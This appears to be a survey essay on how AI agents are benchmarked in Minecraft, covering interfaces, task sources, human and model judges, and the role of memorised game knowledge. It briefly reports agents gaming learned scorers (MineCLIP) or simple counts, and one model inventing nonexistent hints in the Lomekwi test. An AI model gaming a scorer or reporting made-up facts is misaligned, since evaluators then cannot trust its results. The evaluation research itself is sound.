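Astra doesn't always stop early. It played for 141 hours in the Vals AI test. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, it was the Claude models that stopped on their own, while Astra gained an advantage at short time limits by working until time ran out. How long a model keeps working seems to depend on the task and on the program that runs it. Astra was the only model that ran in Codex in LiveCraft, so the experiment can't separate the model's effect from the program's.

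Agents also stop early outside Minecraft. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) found that agents on AutoLab, another benchmark of long tasks, ended 65.6% of runs themselves, after a median of 32% of the time or other budget allowed. They tended to stop just after submitting work, whether or not they were still improving. One remedy is to tell the agent to continue. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) mentions a leaderboard on which testers did this every time GPT-5.5 stopped early. Such a prompt would make a LiveCraft score a better measure of skill, but a worse measure of what the agent does when left alone.

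### Three kinds of help

Researchers often describe an agent simply as having "tools", which covers three different kinds of help.

Privileged information can be as simple as the position of buried ore. Faldor and colleagues report that the Gemini agents also read the number identifying the dragon's current phase of behaviour, which a human has to work out by watching. The agents used what they learned to write rules for the fight, such as approaching the dragon only while it is perched.

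Automated skill is work that software does in the agent's place. For example, `collect_block` does the searching, walking, aiming and digging. A text report that names every visible block also counts, even though it reveals nothing hidden, because it does the recognising, which was hard for most of the models in LiveCraft.

A turn-based clock lets an agent deliberate without the world moving on. An agent that writes programs can get a similar benefit in real time by thinking in advance. The Gemini agents, for example, wrote a loop that kept a player afloat in water, so the program could react at once while the model was busy. Testers can also let a model do more computing before each action. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has found that the amount of computing an agent can use during a task strongly affects its scores on many benchmarks. LiveCraft ran every model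 at medium effort, so it doesn't show how much the models would have gained from more thinking.

LiveCraft only partly separates these kinds of help. Basic tools add automated skill but do not reveal buried blocks. Macro tools add both privileged information and far more automation, so it is unclear how much each contributes to the rise from 51.2 to 98.9. Running the Macro routines with hidden blocks filtered out would show how much the information contributes.

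### Which interface is fair?

One argument for having agents play through the screen is that it makes their results easier to compare with people's. If software finds the tree and does the walking and aiming, the agent and the human are doing different tasks, and the agent's success is weak evidence that it can play as a human does. A screen interface also works in almost any game, whereas somebody has to write a tool interface for each one. Google DeepMind (2025) describes how its agent SIMA learned over 600 skills, such as climbing ladders and opening maps, across a range of commercial games. It used only the screen image and a virtual keyboard and mouse.

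Those who prefer programs reply that a keyboard and mouse suit human hands, and that software normally acts by calling other software. Chess programs, for example, aren't judged on whether they can physically move the pieces. If the aim is to measure planning, an agent that keeps missing the tree can't show whether its plan was good. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* gives an example outside Minecraft. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that people can solve completely. Under rules that allow no added software, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had left some of the puzzles unsolved. The Strands team used its own software to connect an agent to the games, without screenshots, and the agent beat every level.

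That example can also support the other side, because it leaves open how much of the credit belongs to the added software. The same dispute arose over Pokémon in 2025, when Gemini got nearly twice as far as Claude with about a third as many actions. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, a LessWrong post, argued that the runs couldn't be compared because the software around the two models was different, and that with too much of it "we're hardly even testing the models". But the models of the time struggled to leave the first room when they had too little.

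Only a screen interface supports a direct claim that an agent plays as humans do. But LiveCraft's screen interface gives agents less information than human players get. Agents see one still image after each action and nothing during it, though an action may last up to 20 seconds. They also can't hear the hiss of a creeper about to explode. Human players watch continuously and can correct a jump in midair. An agent that fails under these conditions might do better with a continuous view, if it could process one quickly enough.

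Other AI systems can play from the screen. Dreamer 4 chooses a new action for every frame, and Hafner and colleagues report that it reached diamonds through sequences of over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, though in fewer than 1% of games. LiveCraft's result of zero out of 29 therefore doesn't show that AI in general can't play from the screen. It covers only four language models, which act at most once every 14 seconds.

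The program side is right that an agent can be useful or plan well without imitating human hands, but its results support only claims about what the agent itself had to do. The table lists what each interface can test.

| Interface | What success is evidence for | What it cannot test |
|---|---|---|
| Screen, real-time | Seeing, aiming, remembering and reacting, all at once | Which of these was missing when an agent fails |
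| Screen, turn-based | The same, apart from quick reactions | Whether the agent could keep up with a running world |
| Basic tools | Choosing a good next step from accurate information | Recognising objects and controlling the player's movements |
| Macro tools | Choosing the right routines and using them in the right order | Whether the agent could find ore or fight the dragon without them |
| Programs the agent writes | Turning knowledge of the game into working code and repairing it | Playing from the picture, or playing a game that has no such library |

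## Tasks that an item list leaves out

Item lists and the route to the dragon cover only part of what people do in Minecraft. Players also build houses and machines, explore, fight, farm, help one another and invent their own goals. Researchers have had to find other ways to score these activities.

The game stores every block, creature and player as data, which makes some results easy for a program to check.

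| Activity | What a program can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Whether the right blocks are in the right places | Whether a house designed by the agent looks good or suits its surroundings |
| Exploring | Whether the player reached a certain kind of place | Whether the search was sensible or lucky |
| Fighting | Whether the enemy died and the player survived | Whether the player fought well or the enemy fell off a cliff |
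| Farming | How much the player harvested, or which animals are in a pen | Whether the farm is convenient to use |
| Helping others | Whether the requested item arrived | Whether the agent understood what the other player wanted |
| Setting one's own goals | How many different things the player did | Whether they were worth doing |

Building is much easier to score with a blueprint. In *Collaborating Action by Action*, White, Nottingham and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of agents a blueprint and measured how closely the finished building matched it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model they tried, averaged 0.36 out of 1, partly because agents sometimes tore down what their partners had just built. But a blueprint removes the design work, which is much of what people enjoy about building.

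Goals that an agent chooses for itself are the hardest to score, and all of the benchmarks below avoid the problem by assigning the tasks.

### MineDojo's two kinds of task

Fan and colleagues divided MineDojo's tasks into two groups. One group has 1,581 "programmatic" tasks, for which a function reads the game state and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. These tasks cover surviving for a set number of days, harvesting, making tools and fighting. Many are variations on a template, with different terrain, equipment or quantities.

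The other 1,560 tasks are "creative" and have no simple test of success. One is to build a haunted house with a zombie inside, and another is to race by riding a pig. The team wrote 216 of them, took 1,042 from YouTube tutorials and had the language model GPT-3 generate 302.

A model called MineCLIP scores the creative tasks. It was trained on 640,000 short video clips, each paired with what the narrator was saying at the time. MineCLIP takes a written goal and 16 frames of play and returns a number for how well they match. An attempt counts as a success if the number is above a threshold.

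Fan and colleagues compared MineCLIP with human judges on 200 attempts at each of four creative tasks: finding a Nether portal, finding an ocean, digging a hole and laying a carpet. They measured agreement with the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Here P is the share of the attempts MineCLIP marked as successful that people also marked as successful, and R is the share of the attempts people marked as successful that MineCLIP also marked as successful. F1 was between 97% and 100% on all four tasks.

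The agreement is good, but recognising an ocean takes only a glance at the screen, and judging a haunted house is much harder. The team also used MineCLIP both to reward agents during training on these four tasks and to score them afterwards. An agent trained this way may learn to produce pictures that MineCLIP rates highly instead of learning the task. The close agreement with people makes this less likely for the four simple tasks, but the risk would be greater for a harder one.

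### MCU: thousands of small tasks

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023) criticised MineDojo's list of creative tasks in *MCU*. Some entries are duplicates, such as "build a nether portal" and "make a nether portal". They described many others as impossible even for people, including a working calculator made of redstone (the game's equivalent of electrical wiring) and a life-sized replica of "your house". The calculator is possible, since skilled players have built them. But an agent has no house to copy, so nobody could say whether its replica had succeeded.

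Their own benchmark, revised in 2025, has 3,452 "atomic" tasks in 11 categories. They took tasks from earlier benchmarks, the Minecraft Wiki and the game's item data, and added ideas from expert players and language models. They then removed duplicates and tasks that were too hard for people.

An atomic task specifies only a goal, such as "mine stone". The language model GPT-4o writes the starting conditions, which might include rain, a wooden pickaxe or a few irrelevant items. It then checks its output for mistakes, such as supplying cows for a sheep hunt, and a simulator confirms that the set-up commands run. Neither check guarantees that a player can finish the task.

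Testers can join atomic tasks with "and" or "or". The 3,452 tasks form almost six million possible pairs, but a combined task is not always harder than its parts. Suppose an agent succeeds at each of two independent tasks half the time, and has time to try both. Its chance of doing both is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, but its chance of doing at least one is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%.

### A language model as judge

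Zheng and colleagues also use GPT-4o to score attempts. The model first writes criteria for the task, then views every 30th frame (one every 1.5 seconds) and scores the attempt on six dimensions, each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25.

To test GPT-4o's scores, the researchers recruited 20 expert players. In one test, the players watched two attempts at the same task and chose the better one. In the other, they scored single attempts, and the researchers calculated how closely these scores correlated with GPT-4o's. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly.

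| Dimension | F1 on pairs | Correlation on single attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Task progress | 84 | 0.78 |
| Avoiding irrelevant actions | 96 | 0.76 |
| Use of materials | 91 | 0.70 |
| Efficiency | 92 | 0.75 |
| Noticing and correcting errors | 86 | 0.68 |
| Creativity | 100 | 0.63 |

The paper's 91.5% agreement figure is an average of F1 scores. It somewhat overstates agreement because the researchers left out pairs that the players had called a tie or equally bad, which are the hardest to judge. On task progress, the dimension closest to success, the score was 84 overall and only 62 for crafting tasks. MineCLIP averaged 34.6 on the same progress test, far below its near-perfect results on the four simple tasks.

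When two players scored the same attempt, their scores correlated at 0.83 for task progress and 0.69 for creativity. GPT-4o's scores correlated with the players' scores almost as strongly.

### What happened when tasks became harder

Zheng and colleagues tested four agents from 2022 and 2023, all playing from the screen with keyboard and mouse. GROOT imitates a video of someone doing the task, and STEVE-1 follows written instructions. The other two were versions of VPT, which takes no instructions.

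The table gives average task progress, where 1 is the maximum. Several averages in the paper don't match its scores for individual tasks, so these averages are recalculated from the individual scores.

| Tasks (number) | GROOT | STEVE-1 | VPT, imitation only | VPT, after practice for diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation (5) | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Tool use (5) | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
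| Crafting (5) | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Mining (5) | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Combat (5) | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Building (5) | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| All atomic tasks (30) | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Combined tasks (5) | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.34 |

Navigation scores need particular caution. The imitation-only VPT has the highest average, although it could not be given a destination. It probably scored well by wandering as players normally do.

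Three of the agents did worse on the combined tasks than on the atomic ones. The VPT agent trained to find diamonds did about equally well on both, but two of the five combined tasks, making a crafting table and mining a diamond, both from scratch, were close to what it was trained to do. It averaged only 0.10 on the other three.

The researchers also gave GROOT harder versions of six atomic tasks, which lowered its average progress from 0.50 to 0.36. Its score for sleeping in a bed fell from 0.85 to 0.50. In the easy version, the bed stands in front of the agent on an empty plain, while in the hard version both are inside a house, where GROOT sometimes opened a chest or walked out of the door instead. Its score for fighting skeletons fell from 0.56 to 0.30, but its score for mining iron hardly changed.

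A separate experiment suggests one reason why agents struggle with such changes. The researchers trained agents to hunt sheep on sets of 100 to 10 million starting situations. Agents trained on few situations did well on those and poorly on new ones, and the gap closed only at about 10 million. Even then, the agents had not learned to look around when the sheep started behind them.

### BASALT: tasks without a reward function

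The BASALT competitions, held in 2021 and 2022, used tasks that are easy to describe to a person but hard to define in code. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, in *BEDD*, turned them into a lasting benchmark. There are four tasks:

- find a cave;
- make a waterfall and take a picture of it;
- build a pen beside a village house and bring in two animals of the same kind;
- build a new house in the style of a village without damaging the village.

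None of these tasks has a reward function, but agents can learn from almost 14,000 recordings of people doing them. The agents see only the screen and use a keyboard and mouse.

Human judges watched videos of two players attempting the same task and chose the better player, or called it a draw. They also explained their choice and answered more specific questions, such as which player seemed more human. 65 judges made 3,049 comparisons of 17 players: 13 competition entries, an agent that only imitated the recordings, an agent that acted at random, and two human experts from the research team.

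The specific questions revealed weaknesses that a pass-or-fail test would have missed. The winning entry, GoUp, made waterfalls about as often as the human players, but it did much worse at choosing a good place for the waterfall and taking a good picture. On the cave task, it went to promising areas but often failed to recognise a cave, so its developers would have known to fix its cave recognition.

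### How TrueSkill turns comparisons into ratings

Milani and colleagues combined the judges' choices with TrueSkill, a rating system for games. TrueSkill stores two numbers for each player: an estimate of its skill, μ, and the uncertainty of that estimate, σ. New players normally start with μ = 25 and σ = 8.33. After a comparison, the winner's estimate rises and the loser's falls:

μ_winner ← μ_winner + (σ²_winner / c) · v(t)

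μ_loser ← μ_loser − (σ²_loser / c) · v(t)

where

t = (μ_winner − μ_loser) / c and c² = σ²_winner + σ²_loser + 2β².

The constant β, normally 4.17, allows for luck, since the better player sometimes makes the worse recording. The function v(t) is the height of the standard normal curve at t divided by the area under the curve to the left of t. It is large when the result is surprising and close to zero when the favourite wins easily.

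Suppose a judge compares two new agents, A and B, and prefers A. Then c is 13.2, t is 0 and v(t) is 0.80. Each estimate moves by 69.4 / 13.2 × 0.80 ≈ 4.2, so A rises to 29.2 and B falls to 20.8. The uncertainty of both shrinks from 8.33 to 7.19.

If A also wins a second comparison, the estimates move by only 1.8, because A was already the favourite. If B wins it, they move by 5.7, which puts B ahead by 26.5 to 23.5. A draw pulls the two estimates closer together. After many comparisons, the ratings of players who never met can still be compared, because they faced some of the same opponents.

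The final ratings, rescaled so that 0 is roughly average, put both humans far ahead:

| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Human expert 2 | 2.43 |
| Human expert 1 | 2.17 |
| GoUp, best agent | 0.73 |
| UniTeam, second-best agent | 0.13 |
| Simple imitation | −0.32 |
| Random actions | −1.35 |

GoUp was further behind the weaker human (1.44) than it was ahead of simple imitation (1.05). The ratings are relative, so they don't show how often GoUp built an acceptable house, and the rescaled numbers would change if stronger agents joined the comparison. They also describe agents from 2022, so they aren't evidence about how current agents would rank.

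### Requests from players

A helpful agent has to handle requests that were not written as test questions. Mohan Doss, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected such requests for *MineNPC-Task* by having experienced players play alongside an agent and ask for whatever they wanted. For example, a player might name a place "weapon_storage" and later ask for a pickaxe. The agent should remember the place, ask whether the player wants iron or diamond, and bring back the right one.

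The agent ran on GPT-4o and acted through Mineflayer. It could not use commands that create items or teleport players, and it could not search beyond the terrain the server had already sent. It split each request into subtasks and could ask one question if a necessary detail was missing. A validator then passed or failed each subtask based on evidence from the game, such as changes in the inventory, the agent's position, nearby blocks and recent chat.

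Eight players made 44 requests, which the agent split into 216 subtasks. It failed 71 of these, or 33%. Faulty code was the most common cause, with 24 failures. Another six came from phrases such as "the block I'm looking at", which the agent couldn't interpret because it had no information about where the player was looking.

Each request had about five subtasks, so if failures were independent, only about one request in seven would be completed without any failure. Most players still got what they wanted eventually, often by simplifying the request or giving coordinates. The result therefore measures how well a player and an agent work together, and a less patient or less experienced player might get less out of the same agent.

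### Teams working against the clock

Some tasks need several players. *Multi-agent Framework for Time-Sensitive Complementary Collaboration in Minecraft* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TickingCollabBench, a set of 634 timed team tasks. In one type, lava, water or snow advances on the team, which must collect suitable blocks and build a shelter before it arrives. In another, the team must mine blocks that soon disappear, and in a third it must fight a boss monster. Team members have different tools, speeds, ranges of vision or strength, so they need to divide the work according to what each can do.

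To check that the tasks require teamwork, the researchers divide the time the best single agent would need by the time allowed. A ratio above 1 means that no agent could finish alone. The ratio averages 1.11 for the shelter tasks and 1.42 for the mining tasks, though some individual tasks could still be doable alone. The calculation leaves out time spent walking and planning, so it understates the need for help.

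The table shows success rates when one GPT-5.1 model directed the whole team. For comparison, the researchers wrote a conventional program that had complete information about the coming events.

| Task | GPT-5.1, world paused while it thinks | GPT-5.1, real-time | Program with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a shelter | 42% | 15% | 91% |
| Mine disappearing blocks | 62% | 5% | 80% |

Speed was the biggest problem. GPT-5.1 took about 20 seconds to respond, while the team had on average 44 seconds before the disaster struck and 33 before the first blocks disappeared. Pausing the world removed that problem, but GPT-5.1 still performed much worse than the program. Poor planning and the program's extra information may both contribute to the remaining gap, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

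Agents that each made their own plans and negotiated with the others did worse on both tasks because the discussions used up time. White and colleagues had found a similar problem in 2025 on MineCollab, their benchmark for collaborative cooking, crafting and building. As teams grew from two agents to five, success on cooking and crafting fell from as much as 90% to below 30%.

### Narrow checks and broad judgements

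A program can score an agent with little effort and repeat the result, but it measures only what somebody thought to define. Milani and colleagues used simple counts to follow progress on tasks with no reward function. People building a village house, for instance, clicked the right mouse button about 180 times, mostly to place blocks. An agent could match that count by piling up blocks in a field, and the researchers warn against training agents to maximise such numbers.

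Human judges can recognise a mere pile of blocks, but they are expensive. The BASALT comparisons took 273 hours of work and cost about $14,800, or nearly $5 each. Each new agent, and each later version of it, needs new comparisons. Judges may also respond to things that have little to do with the task, such as smooth camera movement.

On a sample of 30 attempts, Zheng and colleagues found that scoring by a model cost about an eighth as much as human scoring and took about a fifth of the time. But a model's verdict can depend heavily on its instructions. GPT-4o's F1 score on mining tasks was 73 when it wrote criteria before judging, and 49 when it didn't. The model can also miss anything that happens between the frames it is given. Because the same model writes the starting conditions, the criteria and the scores, a factual error about the game could affect all three.

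The methods work best in combination. For example, a program can check whether the animals are in the pen, and a judge can assess whether the pen is in a sensible place. People need to re-check a sample of a model judge's verdicts whenever the agents change, because a judge that agreed with people about recordings of the old agents may not agree with them about the new ones.

### Choosing the tasks

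No finite set of tasks covers an open-ended world, so every overall score depends on which tasks the testers include and how much each one counts. If an agent scores pᵢ on task i and the task has weight wᵢ, the overall score is

S = Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ, where the weights add up to 1.

The diamond-trained VPT ranks second of the four agents on an unweighted average of MCU's five combined tasks. If the two tasks close to its training are left out, it ranks last and STEVE-1 overtakes GROOT for first place.

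The source of the tasks also affects the weights. YouTube tutorials favour projects that look good on video, and generating a task for every craftable item favours items that come in many versions. Requests from eight experienced players favour what such players want help with, a possible bias that Mohan Doss and colleagues acknowledge. LiveCraft's community maps favour challenges that players have built for others to finish.

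A benchmark can have many tasks but little variety. TickingCollabBench has 634 tasks of only three types, so it can measure performance on those types precisely but gives no information about farming or house design.

Random sampling can be used to estimate how well an agent does on a list of tasks, but not on everything players do in Minecraft, because nobody has a complete list of that to sample from. For one of their experiments, Zheng and colleagues drew 90 atomic tasks at random from their list. With pass-or-fail scoring, a sample of that size would give an estimate of an agent's average success on the whole list accurate to within about 10 percentage points.

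An agent can perform very differently on two tasks that seem almost identical, so a test that includes only one of them would miss the difference. Fan and colleagues trained one agent on 12 tasks, including hunting cows, which it managed in 47% of attempts. When they asked it to hunt a pig, an animal it had never met in training, it succeeded in 1.3%. After some practice with pigs, it reached 46%.

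## Recalling what is known and finding out what is not

A language model's training text almost certainly included Minecraft recipes, walkthroughs and advice on where to dig for diamonds, so a model that makes an iron pickaxe may just be recalling how. A critic can therefore object that its success shows good recall of one very well-documented game and little ability to cope with an unfamiliar one. This objection applies to all three reported dragon kills, but not to DreamerV3, which found diamonds without any human material.

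### Knowing, doing and discovering

An agent knows the recipe for a diamond pickaxe if it can list the materials. To carry out the recipe, it must find the diamonds, reach them alive and bring them back. To discover the recipe, it must work it out from the game without being told it, for example by trying different arrangements in the crafting grid until a pickaxe appears.

Early language models were only moderately accurate on Minecraft recipes. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) tested Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. It gave the right ingredients for 66% of items, and both the right ingredients and quantities for 55%. On 37 items from the tool part of the technology tree, the figures were 81% and 69%. The researchers therefore had their agent treat each recipe from Codex as a guess to check in the game. Zhu and colleagues were also wary of relying on memory. They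 instructed GPT-3.5, "Don't make plans purely based on your experience", and asked it to think about the functions it could call. Gemini 4 Argon evidently recalls much more than Codex did, since it reached the dragon without any advice about the game.

Carrying out a known recipe can be harder than recalling it. In *EviCraft*, language-model agents had an hour of game time to get as far as they could towards opening the End portal. They played the same ten worlds under two rules. Under the first, their tools could use only what the agent had seen or touched. Under the second, the tools could also use information about nearby buried blocks, as Mineflayer's block search does. Three mid-sized models reached a diamond in 32% to 40% of runs under the first rule and in 76% to 94% under the second.

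The models had the same stored facts about diamonds with or without data on hidden blocks, so the difference in scores came from finding the diamonds. For two models, removing only the line-of-sight requirement closed at least 93% of the gap. The strongest of the six models reached a diamond in 72% of runs without the hidden-block data, a lower rate than any of the three mid-sized models achieved with it.

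### Filtering out game knowledge

One way to reduce the role of memory is to leave out tasks that depend on it. *MineExplorer* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, May 2026) started from 3,382 of the small tasks in MCU. It gave Claude Opus 4.6 each task with a summary of Minecraft's rules and asked whether the task required knowledge that departs from common sense, such as the fact that lighting a frame of obsidian makes a portal. After removing the tasks that did, it kept 1,497, or 44%.

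They then built longer tasks from chains of up to four small ones. The instruction gives the final goal but leaves out some of the earlier steps. An agent told to mine a certain block, for example, may first need to prepare a tool that the instruction doesn't mention. Walking up to something visible doesn't count as a hidden step. Several language-model agents designed the tasks, the scenes and the checks. People then rejected the faulty ones, leaving 813 of 1,039. Each attempt lasted up to three minutes of game time, and a program checked every step.

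The table shows success rates in per cent for three of the 18 models, and the average share of steps that Claude Opus 4.6 completed.

| Small tasks in the chain | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Steps completed by Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.7 | 74.2 | 40.4 | 77.7 |
| 2 | 32.7 | 28.7 | 10.2 | 56.7 |
| 3 | 20.7 | 15.2 | 8.3 | 55.4 |
| 4 | 12.3 | 8.4 | 2.6 | 53.4 |

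Ju and colleagues conclude that models struggle to coordinate hidden prerequisites over longer stretches of play. Much of the drop is just arithmetic, though. If Claude completed each step of a four-task chain 53.4% of the time, independently of the others, it would finish the chain in

0.534^4 ≈ 8%

of attempts, and it actually finished 12%. The share of steps it completed hardly changed between two tasks and four, so the longer chains are harder mainly because more has to go right. The larger change comes between one task and two, where that share falls from 78% to 57%. This is where instructions start to leave things out, although the scenes also become more complicated.

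More time would probably not have helped much. Claude's successful attempts took an average of about seven seconds of game time, out of 180 available. It failed most often at navigation, and it mistook the goal in only about a tenth of its failures.

People checked the tasks and rated recordings of Claude's attempts, but the results include no score for people playing the tasks, so it is unclear how a newcomer would do on a four-task chain in three minutes.

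The filter removes tasks that an agent can't do without knowing Minecraft, but a model that knows Minecraft can still use that knowledge on the remaining tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 also helped write the tasks, did the filtering and then came first. The human checks make it less likely that this gave Claude much of an advantage, but they don't rule it out.

### Finding a regularity and using it

In April 2026, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?*, tested agents on redstone, where even a well-read model often gets the details wrong. Each of their 25 tasks asks for a circuit that lights lamps in a given pattern when someone presses a button. There are five types of task:

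- light all the lamps at once;
- do the same through a trunk wire with branches;
- light the lamps in sequence with set delays;
- light lamps at different distances at the same moment;
- keep the lamps lit for a set time.

Each type comes in five sizes, from 4 lamps to 64.

A program tests a finished circuit by pressing the button and recording which lamps are on at every tick. The circuit passes only if the lamps follow the pattern to within one tick. The agent doesn't have to explain why its design works. It can press the button itself up to 50 times per task, watch what happens and rebuild.

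The signal in redstone wire starts with a strength of up to 15 and loses one with each block, so it travels at most 15 blocks. A repeater restores it to full strength, but works in only one direction and adds a delay. Suppose four lamps must light together and their wires are 4, 8, 12 and 16 blocks long. The longest wire needs a repeater, which makes its lamp light late. The agent therefore has to delay the other three signals by the same amount, even though they would reach their lamps without a repeater.

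The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, solved an average of 26% of the tasks over eight runs. GPT-5.2 solved 25.5% and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21%. Zhou and colleagues then added help in stages to see where the agents were failing. First they gave hints that named a topic, such as "signal flow direction", without explaining it. This doubled Gemini's success rate to 52.5%. Next they added a "scientist", a second agent that took questions from the first, ran controlled experiments and wrote the findings in a shared notebook. That raised the rate to 64%.

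Gemini also did better with structured notes. It reached 58% with free-form summaries in the notebook, and the full 64% when each entry stated a rule, the evidence for it, the conditions under which it held and an example.

These results suggest two main weaknesses. Without hints, the agents often failed to notice that they needed to find something out. With the hints and the experimental results, they still made construction mistakes. In one 32-lamp circuit, backward repeaters cut off 24 of the lamps. An agent can know that repeaters work in one direction and still place one backward. Even with all the help, no model solved a 64-lamp task. Those tasks make up a fifth of the set, so Gemini's overall score of 64% means it solved 80% of the others.

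However, the experiment doesn't fully separate discovery from recall. One hint, "Signal-Strength-Decay", almost gives the rule, and a model that has read about redstone may need only that reminder. The scientist agent also had a basic Minecraft wiki. Some of the improvement could therefore come from remembering or looking up the right fact. Zhou and colleagues plan to randomise the game's rules, which would make prior knowledge and the wiki much less useful.

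### Finding the way through real places

*Mine Odyssey* (Cao, Li and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark of 180 navigation tasks in 30 Minecraft reconstructions of real places, including Midtown Manhattan, Buckingham Palace and the *Titanic*. Each task names between 2 and 12 stops to visit in order. Knowing Minecraft's recipes doesn't help an agent find stops such as the Queen's Bedroom in the White House. There are no monsters and the agent can't dig or build, but the world keeps running while it thinks.

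The agent receives screenshots from the player's viewpoint and can open a map of the area it has explored, with the destinations marked. Another marker appears in the player's view when a destination is within 32 blocks. The agent can also request text about the player's state, but it never gets the exact coordinates of a destination, and automatic path-finding is switched off.

The agent uses this evidence by writing commands and short programs. On a task in Tokyo's Ueno Park, Gemini 3.8 Flash measured the distance in pixels between its position and the destination on the map, converted it into game coordinates, and used them to choose its direction. In the Plaza Hotel, GPT-6 Astra tried out individual movements on a staircase and combined four of them into one circuit of the stairwell. It then looped the circuit to climb 24 blocks with a single command.

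Astra completed 85.6% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 73.9%. The other six models ranged from 50.6% for Claude Opus 5 to 15.6% for GLM-5.3-Flash. Gemini wrote programs to analyse images more often than any other model, but it completed only 26.7% of the tasks and spent over half its turns almost standing still.

The better agents recovered more quickly from wrong turns. In the White House, Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came through the same doorway and found the way ahead blocked. Astra looked around, went back and found another route in 2.4 minutes. DeepSeek kept revisiting nearby rooms for 142.7 minutes until it ran out of turns.

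Cao and colleagues also marked the route with a green trail on the ground for two of the weaker models, DeepSeek and GLM. DeepSeek's success rate fell by 2.8 percentage points and GLM's stayed the same. The drop is only about five tasks and may be chance, but showing these models the route clearly wasn't enough for them to follow it.

Astra did very badly in LiveCraft, where it had to use the screen in real time. Judging by this result, though, it can find its way through a running world using screenshots, at least when it has a map, can write programs and has nothing to fight.

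A model may still rely partly on recall, because it could have read about the layout of a famous building. The researchers walked the routes to confirm that they were possible but report no human success rate.

### Changing the rules

A more direct test is to change the rules so that what the agent remembers is no longer true. *NovelCraft* (2022) describes a modified Minecraft in which the agent has to make a pogo stick, which takes about 60 actions. When some trees stop producing rubber, a plan that used to work fails.

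In *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured how well agents cope with such changes. They used a text version of the game in which every valid action succeeds, so clumsy movement couldn't affect the result. The planner was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model. It started with three human-written plans and its own guesses at the recipes.

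The researchers changed the materials that some items require, the action that produces them (mining, crafting or smelting), or both. The agent's starting knowledge was enough to obtain 16 of the goal items under the ordinary rules and 9 under the largest change. After each step the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, although when it obtained a new item it could also record what it had used up.

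One way to correct the language model's beliefs was to ask it to revise them. The alternative was a procedure, written by the researchers, that counted successes and failures for each item and stopped trying an action once its failures exceeded its successes by two. If the procedure had ruled out all three actions, it treated the recipe as wrong. It then tried the ingredients of items with similar names, in larger quantities each time.

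The table shows how many of the 67 recipes the agent had right after 3,000 steps, in per cent.

| What corrects the recipes | What corrects the actions | Ordinary rules | Materials changed | Actions changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Procedure | 97 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Procedure | Language model | 93 | 93 | 12 | 12 |
| Language model | Procedure | 57 | 30 | 57 | 29 |
| Nothing | Nothing | 46 | 13 | 19 | 11 |

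Without any correction, the agent had 46% of the recipes right in the ordinary game and 11% when both materials and actions changed. One false belief can block many later items, because an agent that keeps trying to mine something it now has to craft never obtains anything that depends on it. The language model corrected actions fairly well under the ordinary rules, where the right answer agreed with its training data, but failed almost completely when the right answer contradicted that data.

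The written procedure had a major advantage because its designers knew that there were only three possible actions and that recipes stayed the same once changed. The language model was also small. A current frontier model that keeps careful notes might do much better, and could perhaps write a similar procedure itself. Even so, the experiment shows that a score in the ordinary game can greatly overstate how well an agent learns rules.

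Renaming things is a weaker test than changing how they work. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised tic-tac-toe by replacing its symbols or rewriting it as a number game. The models played about as well as before, often because they recognised the game from its rules.

New names can also mislead a model. *Lomekwi* (2026), a test of tool discovery, at first used nonsense words such as "mifkand" for its objects. In one run, Claude Opus invented a fantasy game around these words, including a hint that had never appeared and a "rollback ward" that didn't exist. Using single letters as names avoided this problem.

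### People look things up too

Defenders of language-model agents can reply that human players also rely on what others have found out. Few people work out for themselves how to open the End portal. Most read a wiki, watch a video or ask a friend. A child who kills the dragon after watching a video has still killed it, and by that standard an agent that remembers a guide isn't cheating.

The reply is convincing when the claim is only that an agent can play Minecraft. It doesn't support the further claim that the agent could master a game nobody had described to it, which people can also do. *DiG-bench* (Griffiths, Kurth-Nelson and Whittington, 2026) contains 70 small games in which players have to discover both the rules and what counts as winning, and humans beat every one.

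The reply also does not cover privileged information. A player can learn from a guide how deep diamonds usually lie, but not where the nearest one is in a new world.

### What a fair allowance would be

How much an agent may know in advance should depend on the kind of player it is meant to match. In every case, the map should be new to the agent, and it should not be shown blocks that are hidden from view.

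| Player to match | What the agent may know | Rules of the game | What success would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | Common sense, the controls and any help built into the game | Unfamiliar | It can find out how a new world works |
| Player with a guide | The same, plus the guide that the person has | Unfamiliar, but explained in the guide | It can understand instructions and carry them out |
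| Expert | Anything it remembers, plus notes from earlier games | Ordinary | It can use expert knowledge in a new world |

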